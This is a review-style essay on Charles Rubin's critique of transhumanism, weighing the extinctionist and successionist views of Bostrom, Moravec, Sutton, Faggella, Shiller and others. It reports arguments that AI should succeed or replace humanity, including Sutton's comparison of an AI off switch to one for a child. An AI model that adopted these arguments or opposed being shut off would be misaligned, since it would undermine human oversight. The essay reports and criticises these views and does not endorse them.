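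Rubin replied in *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011) that if the machines wouldn't be hostile for familiar reasons, they wouldn't be friendly for familiar reasons either. He argued that machines that learn from programmers will pick up the moral disagreements of ordinary people, and that being no worse than an average person is a low standard for something with enormous power. If the machines instead become morally better than us, we would be like children to them. When a machine did something that looked wrong, we couldn't tell whether it had failed or had understood something we hadn't. It could show us its reasoning, but a person might need several lifetimes to work through it. Rubin concluded that people could have little more than "mere faith" in such machines, and he enjoyed the irony of materialists ending up dependent on faith.

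The dilemma is real, but Rubin overstates it. Patients can't follow everything a surgeon knows, yet they still have evidence about which surgeons to trust, such as past results, other surgeons' opinions and whether the explanations hold up. People could check machines in similar ways, at least while the machines' decisions had results that people could understand. The checks would be weakest in the case that worries Rubin most, a single irreversible decision by a mind far beyond ours.

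Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman took Rubin's side in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same issue. They imagine a child asking a robot babysitter for ice cream. Even this seemingly harmless request would require a conscientious robot to consider nutrition, the child's mood, the parents' wishes and how much force to use if the child helped himself. More computing power would improve the robot's predictions but wouldn't determine how it should weigh one outcome against another. They also argue that a being without longings much like ours can't sympathise with us, and so "cannot be our friend". They may be right about friendship, but people can be safe from a machine that isn't their friend, and they don't show that a machine without sympathy couldn't reliably leave people alone.

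Rubin also worries that even if the machines behave perfectly, people who hand more and more of their decisions to them may find it harder to see what they themselves are for. He takes this worry from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921. The robots in the play kill almost everyone, but women had already stopped having children, which one character blames on a world in which nobody has to work or suffer. Rubin doesn't say that this must happen.

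### The people who now want successors

In 2003 Rubin called most of the extinctionist project "presently science fiction". That description still fits mind uploading, but not machine intelligence, which now does much of the work of skilled programmers and researchers. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo found people in San Francisco who expected AI to be improving itself within months.

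In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award that year, argued that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He thinks so because no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

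Sutton encourages people to feel good about machine successors. He sees the universe moving from things that replicate without understanding themselves to things that minds design, and thinks we should be proud of our part in that change. He says it feels to him like a choice whether we call the AIs our offspring or are horrified by them. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (2025), he compared wanting an off switch for AI to wanting one for a child, and said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

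In September 2025, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Sigal Samuel, 2026) reports that he asked the audience whether to tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes". He described consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it for now. He thought we should consider letting machines carry it if they could take it further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine.

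Neither man promises his listeners that they will survive, so Rubin's argument about bodies and identity doesn't apply to their views. Neither does his complaint that nobody would be there to enjoy the benefits, since both men intend the benefits for the machines. The argument about identity still applies to people who hope to merge with machines or upload themselves. Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks there are many such people and complains that the new label hides them. They also want posthumans to take over, but want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves.

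Against Sutton and Faggella, Rubin has to rely on his claims about values. He has a good case against Sutton. When Patel suggested giving AIs robust, prosocial values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values we can all agree on. If there aren't, it's hard to see why anyone should be proud of the transition. Patel also pointed out that kinship is a weak reason to hand over power. The Nazis were human, and nobody would hand power to a generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants.

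The last step of Sutton's argument for inevitability, that power goes to the most intelligent, is weak. He told Patel that most people have no influence over atom bombs or nation states, and the few who do aren't obviously the most intelligent. He also said that change should be voluntary, but if power goes to the most intelligent whatever anyone wants, people's consent makes no difference to the outcome. One of Teslo's acquaintances, who builds AI at a large lab, shares Sutton's belief in inevitability but not his pride. He told her that he wouldn't choose rule by a benevolent machine but can't see any other option.

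Faggella wants successors that are conscious and whose lives contain a great deal of value. People can understand that standard and could try to find out whether a given machine meets it. They can't do this for kinds of value that nobody can imagine, so when Faggella appeals to those, he is asking people to prefer something on faith, as Rubin said Bostrom did.

### What ignorance can justify

Even if Rubin is right that we can't know what the successors would value, their world wouldn't necessarily be worse than ours. He sometimes says only that its superiority is an open question, but he also calls the extinctionist vision a "dangerous delusion", and not knowing the successors' values isn't enough to justify that stronger claim.

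Ignorance matters to a decision when one of the options is irreversible. If humanity handed over the world and then discovered that its successors were cruel or felt nothing, it couldn't take the world back. Waiting would let it learn more about the machines and still hand over the world later. This is a reason to delay, but not to refuse for ever, and it is weaker if waiting is dangerous, as Verdoux believes.

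Faggella's machines could carry consciousness to other stars while people went on living here, so the case for replacing humanity needs a further argument. Derek Shiller, a philosopher quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, offers one. He thinks we may soon be able to make artificial creatures with whatever psychological traits we choose. If so, he argues, we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to creatures with better lives than ours.

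Shiller assumes that the builders choose the machines' traits, so they aren't ignorant of what they are getting. Rubin wrote in 2003 that there might be some reason to seek the end of the human world if it were evil on balance. Shiller's argument requires only that the machines' lives be better than human lives, even if human lives aren't bad. They disagree about whether people with worthwhile lives are entitled to carry on when something better could take their place, and learning more about the machines wouldn't settle that.

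## How free choice could end humanity, and what Rubin proposes instead

Shiller wants people to cause human extinction deliberately. Rubin thinks humanity could also disappear through many smaller decisions by people who only wanted better lives. He needs this argument against Bostrom and More because neither wants machines to displace anybody.

### From free choice to pressure

In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) describes a world where people may choose enhancement or stay as they are, and others respect either choice. He expects a continuum from unmodified to heavily modified people, with no sharp line between two species.

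Rubin doubts that people would stay spread out along it. Transhumanists argue against bans by saying that whoever holds back will lose to whoever doesn't. If that is true of companies and armies, it should be true of job applicants too. The reviewer for Law & Liberty suggests that enhanced people might produce so much more that everyone else would have little to contribute, and anyone who had refused enhancement would have "freely" accepted a much lower place in society.

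Rubin compares enhancement to television. In 2008 few Americans had a big plasma screen and the widest choice of channels, but nearly everyone had some kind of set, and only a tiny fraction of those without one were refusing on principle. One could see this as a continuum of televisions, or see an isolated minority without any. He expects people to choose different enhancements, and nearly all of them to buy as much as they can.

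Bostrom expects the price of genetic enhancements to fall, as it did for computers, and suggests that social security could pay for them. Rubin replies that if progress never stops, there will always be some new advantage that only the rich can afford. Bostrom also separates enhancements that are good in themselves, such as better health, from those that help one person by putting rivals at a disadvantage, such as height. He wants society to encourage the first kind and de-emphasize the second. But he doesn't explain how, and a parent who wants a tall child still has good reason to choose height.

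One weakness of the television comparison is that people without televisions still exist. Most Amish families refuse to own one, and the Amish population has been growing for generations. Rubin gives good reasons to expect unenhanced people to be few and poor, but that would not make them extinct.

### The children of people who refuse

Rubin says transhumanists delight in pointing out that anyone who objects to very long lives is free to die. Consistent "bioluddites", as transhumanists call their opponents, would therefore be "self-eliminating". This is true of individuals, but a community whose members die at 80 can last indefinitely if they have children who also stay human, so Rubin's argument depends on what happens to the children.

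Bostrom writes in the FAQ that parents arguably have a moral responsibility to use safe and effective genetic methods, just as they have a duty to find medical care for a sick child. He would leave this to their consciences and have the law step in only in extreme cases, such as when a parent wants a modification that would harm the child or "drastically curtail its options in life". Rubin answers that the state can already treat parents' refusal of a necessary blood transfusion for their child as neglect. He suggests that once most children have a certain modification, refusing it may look like choosing a preventable disability for one's child.

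Rubin stretches Bostrom's passage, which is about a parent who does something to a child, to cover a parent who declines to act. But Bostrom himself draws the comparison with medical care, and it makes Rubin's prediction reasonable for some changes. Courts might well come to treat a cheap, safe protection against a fatal disease as they treat a transfusion. They would be less likely to insist on higher intelligence, because no state takes children away from parents who won't hire a tutor. The legal pressure would therefore be strongest for the changes that did least to make a child posthuman. And if the state did force enhancement on families, humanity would not be ending through free choice.

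Bostrom suggests independent societies, "voluntarily secluded from the rest of the world", for people who want to live traditionally. Rubin thinks the seclusion might stop being voluntary as soon as ordinary humans seemed dangerous to themselves or to posthumans. He asks whether posthumans would respect our choices the way we respect those of our children, our pets or nuisance animals.

To reassure readers about posthumans, Bostrom points out that the tallest 90 percent of people could in principle gang up on the shortest tenth, but don't. Rubin calls the example bizarre, because parents were already giving short children growth hormone. A simpler objection is that short people are as clever and as well armed as tall ones. Bostrom's better example is people with reduced mental capacities, whom modern societies protect even though many couldn't defend themselves. But their protectors are relatives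 and fellow citizens, and posthumans might feel no such tie to us.

Rubin admits that all this "cannot prove that successful transhumanism will result in human extinction". He also doesn't believe that competition always defeats restraint. He notes that Kurzweil, though an enthusiast, joined the technology critic Bill Joy in opposing publication of the genome of the 1918 flu virus. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have partly failed, but hardly anyone concludes that weapon designs should be published online. Rubin argues only that if competition is as strong as transhumanists claim when they oppose bans, it would also make staying human very hard. Transhumanists can avoid that conclusion by conceding that restraint sometimes works, but then they lose an argument against bans.

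### Choice without an account of the good

In his 2006 essay, Rubin wrote that the "enhancement races" begin with a sensible wish for a longer, healthier life and end with people insisting that nobody may tell them what they can't have. He thought transhumanists discussed whether enhancements would be safe and affordable, but hardly asked whether getting what we want might make us worse. Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft developer, had praised mood control at the touch of a button. Rubin pointed out that a pimp could use an implant that switched on sexual desire, and an army could use one that induced rage.

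James Hughes, who directed the World Transhumanist Association, imagined people programming their own moral dispositions, with settings that included Islamic law and Ayn Rand's selfishness. In the 2008 chapter, Rubin asks where the wish to pick one setting over another would come from. If someone can turn benevolence on and off, some other part of his character has to decide when, and adding settings doesn't improve that part.

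He builds on this to accuse transhumanism of nihilism. More writes that every limit can be questioned and that rational thinkers accept no final intellectual authorities. Rubin concludes that reason then rests only on the will of the person reasoning, so transhumanism amounts to "everything is permitted". He adds that transhumanists are doubtless decent people and that many would reject this conclusion.

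Bostrom and Pearce have good grounds to reject this charge. Bostrom condemns coercive eugenics, says that every being able to feel pain has some moral status, and holds that it would be wrong to let people die unnecessarily so that better ones can replace them. Someone can be willing to question these rules and still live by them. The charge fits Pearce even less, because he has a definite view of what is good, which is happiness. Rubin disputes whether that view is right.

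A narrower criticism still holds, which is that letting each person choose doesn't help anyone work out what is worth choosing. Liberal societies have always left that question open, and people have answered it by drawing on their families, their religions and their experience of needing one another. Transhumanists propose to change the needs and limits behind much of that experience, so they have more reason than other liberals to say what they think a good life is.

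### Whether Bostrom belongs with Moravec

Near the start of the book, Rubin writes that transhumanists foresee the end of present-day humanity and of nature in its present form, and that for them this is "the deliberate goal sought". Bostrom denies this in the FAQ, where he writes that transhumanists do not aim "to replace existing humans" with superior beings, and that they want people to have the option of becoming posthuman. He also warns, when defining "posthuman", that the word does not imply there are no humans left. He says a disaster could kill off intelligent life or permanently cripple its prospects before anyone becomes posthuman. He thinks it would be too optimistic to put the chance of this below 20 percent, and he calls reducing the risk a moral duty.

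Bostrom and Moravec agree that a mind could run on a machine and that the human form has no special value. They disagree about the people who stay behind. Moravec expects robots to displace them and is content with that, while Bostrom wants laws and institutions to protect them. So Bostrom isn't an extinctionist by Rubin's own definition. The milder phrase "*de facto* advocates" depends on the argument about competition, which Rubin concedes is not a proof.

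Rubin finds a real tension in the FAQ when he asks "what mature, rational decision could be made to remain human?" Bostrom calls the acceptance of ageing and death "deathism" and says it has become dangerous. Someone who thinks that staying human is mostly a mistake should expect humans to become rarer as people grow better informed. Bostrom can answer that tolerance means respecting choices one regrets, as he says about people who would still choose to die. This defends his intentions well, but it doesn't make the decline in the number of humans any less likely.

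### What transhumanists replied

No prominent transhumanist seems to have published a full reply to the book. The best-documented exchange came four years earlier, after Rubin responded on the Futurisms blog to an essay by Hughes about democracy and technocracy. Hughes had written that he "would be tempted" to hand our fate to an enlightened despot if he could convince himself it was the only way forward. Rubin took this as a sign of what transhumanists really want, and quoted Tocqueville on the evils of despotism.

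Munkittrick (2010), in *New Atlantis' Response to Hughes' Problems of Transhumanism*, answered that Hughes had spent the essay failing to convince himself and had condemned despotism outright a few paragraphs earlier. Munkittrick's reading fits the lines he quotes better. He also complained that the blog's writers never disclosed their own values, so he knew only what they were against. His own view is that rights depend on mental abilities such as autonomy and empathy, and so could extend to beings that aren't human.

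Adam Keiper of The New Atlantis emailed him that the blog existed to criticise the movement and had never set out to offer a grand philosophy, and compared its writers to "food critics who want to help you find a better restaurant." That fairly describes a blog's job, but Rubin's main complaint is that transhumanists have no account of the good life, and he could hardly keep making that complaint without giving an account of his own.

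Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger, was more receptive. The New Atlantis reported that he had described a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking and had credited the blog, especially an essay by Rubin, with prompting him. The report didn't identify the problem or the essay. A commenter who then read Rubin's paper couldn't see the problem. He expected transhumanists and traditional people to form separate city-states that traded with each other, while the most radical left for space. This is Bostrom's idea of secluded communities, except that some posthumans would move away too.

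### Modesty and the fall of Icarus

In the book's last chapter, Rubin gives the kind of positive account that Munkittrick had asked for. He uses Bruegel's *Landscape with the Fall of Icarus* as its symbol. In the myth, Icarus flies too near the sun, the wax in the wings his father made melts, and he drowns. In the painting, a farmer ploughs, a shepherd stands among his sheep and a ship sails past, while only Icarus's legs are still visible as he sinks into the sea.

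Blitz's review in the Claremont Review of Books quotes Rubin's remark that people who lived four thousand years before the painter already tended crops and animals, traded goods and had "disobedient children". Rubin thinks people can recognise progress because so much of human life stays familiar. A farmer from any of those centuries could say whether a better plough had improved his life, but nobody could make that comparison if everything about the farmer had changed too.

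Modesty, then, allows innovation as long as people judge it by its effect on ordinary life. According to Law & Liberty, Rubin thinks a life gets its meaning from a person's history with other people and the world. That history includes the quirks that an improved mind might delete as glitches. He wants society to adopt new technologies slowly enough to learn whether they did the good people hoped for.

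A reader commenting on Messerly's (2016) *Summary of Charles T. Rubin's, "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature"* called Rubin's outlook "Panglossian". He wrote that praising the human condition is fine for someone enjoying the good life in an industrialised nation, but harder for someone who is sick or poor. The criticism is partly unfair, since Rubin wants to cure the sick, but it does expose a difficulty with using continuity as a standard. For thousands of years parents expected to bury some of their children, and nobody thinks life became less human when most of them stopped having to. Rubin therefore needs a reason other than age for saying which continuities are worth keeping.

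### Where to draw the line

Comfort made a similar objection in Issues in Science and Technology. "Scale back to where?" he asked, and wondered whether Rubin wanted a "federal modesty commission" to enforce the limit. He thought modesty was too subjective to be a policy and mainly expressed Rubin's own moral identity. Rubin replied in The New Atlantis that one could just as easily mock Comfort's humility by proposing a federal humility commission, which is true but doesn't answer the question of where the limit should be.

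Rubin gave a partial answer in his 2006 essay. He argued that transhumanists who begin their case with disabled people assume a norm of health, and that the same norm could justify refusing technologies that go beyond it. His example was Michael Chorost, who wrote a book about his cochlear implant. Chorost was happy to hear more like other people and didn't lament that he still couldn't hear the low notes of whales.

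The norm works well for hearing but badly for life span. Bostrom notes that the average life span was between 20 and 30 years for most of our species' history, so either people now live unhealthily long or the norm has changed. Still, a vague line can be useful. Countries set a minimum driving age without believing that everyone becomes competent on the same birthday, and they could likewise decide about enhancements one at a time.

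Comfort preferred to argue that biology is too complicated for us to direct our evolution, which he called an argument from humility. As evidence, he wrote that in 1910 Mendelian genetics appeared to explain heredity completely, and that people used it to justify segregation, restrictions on marriage and forced sterilisation. The example supports Rubin's reply that the moral question remains, because forced sterilisation would have been wrong even if the genetics had been right.

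In practice, Comfort and Rubin are closer than the exchange suggests, since Rubin also warns that people will fail to predict what enhancements do. If biology became predictable, Rubin would still object, but Comfort's objection would no longer apply.

The Law & Liberty reviewer, whom Rubin thanks in the book's acknowledgements, liked the argument but doubted it could persuade people. Rubin compares transhumanism with Marxism, which also promised a perfected society and gave its followers a place in the vanguard. Liberal countries leave each person to find his own purpose, and the reviewer thought this made them permanently vulnerable to anyone offering a grander one. He asked how a regard for ordinary life could dissuade people drawn to such a vision.

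The history of Marxism is more encouraging for Rubin than this implies. Many people turned against Soviet communism because daily life under it compared badly with life in the West, which is the test Rubin recommends. Transhumanism may do better on that test, because some of the medicine transhumanists promise would improve daily life.

### Responsibility for a future without us

In 2023 Rubin returned to the subject in The New Atlantis, reviewing *The Revolt Against Humanity* by the poet and critic Adam Kirsch. Kirsch argued that transhumanists and the most radical environmentalists agree that humanity is probably nearing its end, and should be. Rubin had drawn the same comparison in *The Green Crusade* in 1994. He was dismayed by the ending of Kirsch's book, which praised both movements for their spirit of self-sacrifice and hoped only that we would not be unlucky enough to belong to the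 last generation.

Rubin called this irresponsible, in a sense he took from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people have a duty to work for the continued existence of mankind. Kirsch had granted that our projects would become absurd if we knew the species would vanish in fifty years. Rubin argued that they would be even more absurd if we planned to vanish. Somebody would have to keep institutions running and repair what broke until the last day, and people who wanted no human future would have little reason to bother. He did not blame extinctionists for the decay of institutions today.

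He also considered whether the death of the species might give life meaning, as some think individual death does. He answered that a person's death has meaning partly because the person is a link in a chain of generations, which extinction would break.

This is persuasive against environmentalists who want nobody to come after us. It is weaker against people who want machine successors, since they have a future to work for. Sutton and Faggella don't seem short of motivation. The danger is that they care about building the successors and neglect the institutions that only humans need.

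The astronomer Milan Ćirković defended the transhumanists in *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He agreed with Rubin that working towards extinction would be absurd, if extinction means destruction rather than a change into beings who keep human values and add to them. He rejected Kirsch's pairing of the two movements because, in his view, most transhumanists see the end of ordinary humanity as neither necessary nor desirable. He argued that new forms of life need not eliminate old ones, since bacteria flourished after complex cells evolved and birds diversified alongside mammals.

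Ćirković also named a "Rubin's fallacy", after the claim in Rubin's 2006 essay that the party of post-humanity "gives up on mankind, which it barely understands." He asked who does understand mankind, and who invited them to speak for it. He cited *Eclipse of Man* only in a footnote, as evidence that Rubin knows his science.

Ćirković's examples from biology show that coexistence is possible, but they help less in judging how likely it is when two populations want the same land and energy. Many large mammals did not survive the spread of humans. He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that natural selection doesn't favour preferring one's own generation to strange descendants such as AIs. But Bostrom insists in the FAQ that being natural doesn't make something good, and a transhumanist who accepts that can't appeal to what natural selection favours.

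Ćirković makes a stronger case when he says staying merely human is unstable. He asks whether it would require bans on advanced AI research or space settlement, and whether unenhanced people could manage climate change or stop a fanatic with weapons of mass destruction. Rubin doesn't propose to freeze anything, so he can accept many of the improvements needed to deal with such problems. But each improvement people accept becomes part of the ordinary life by which they judge the next one. After enough modest steps, their descendants could be posthuman without anyone noticing a break.
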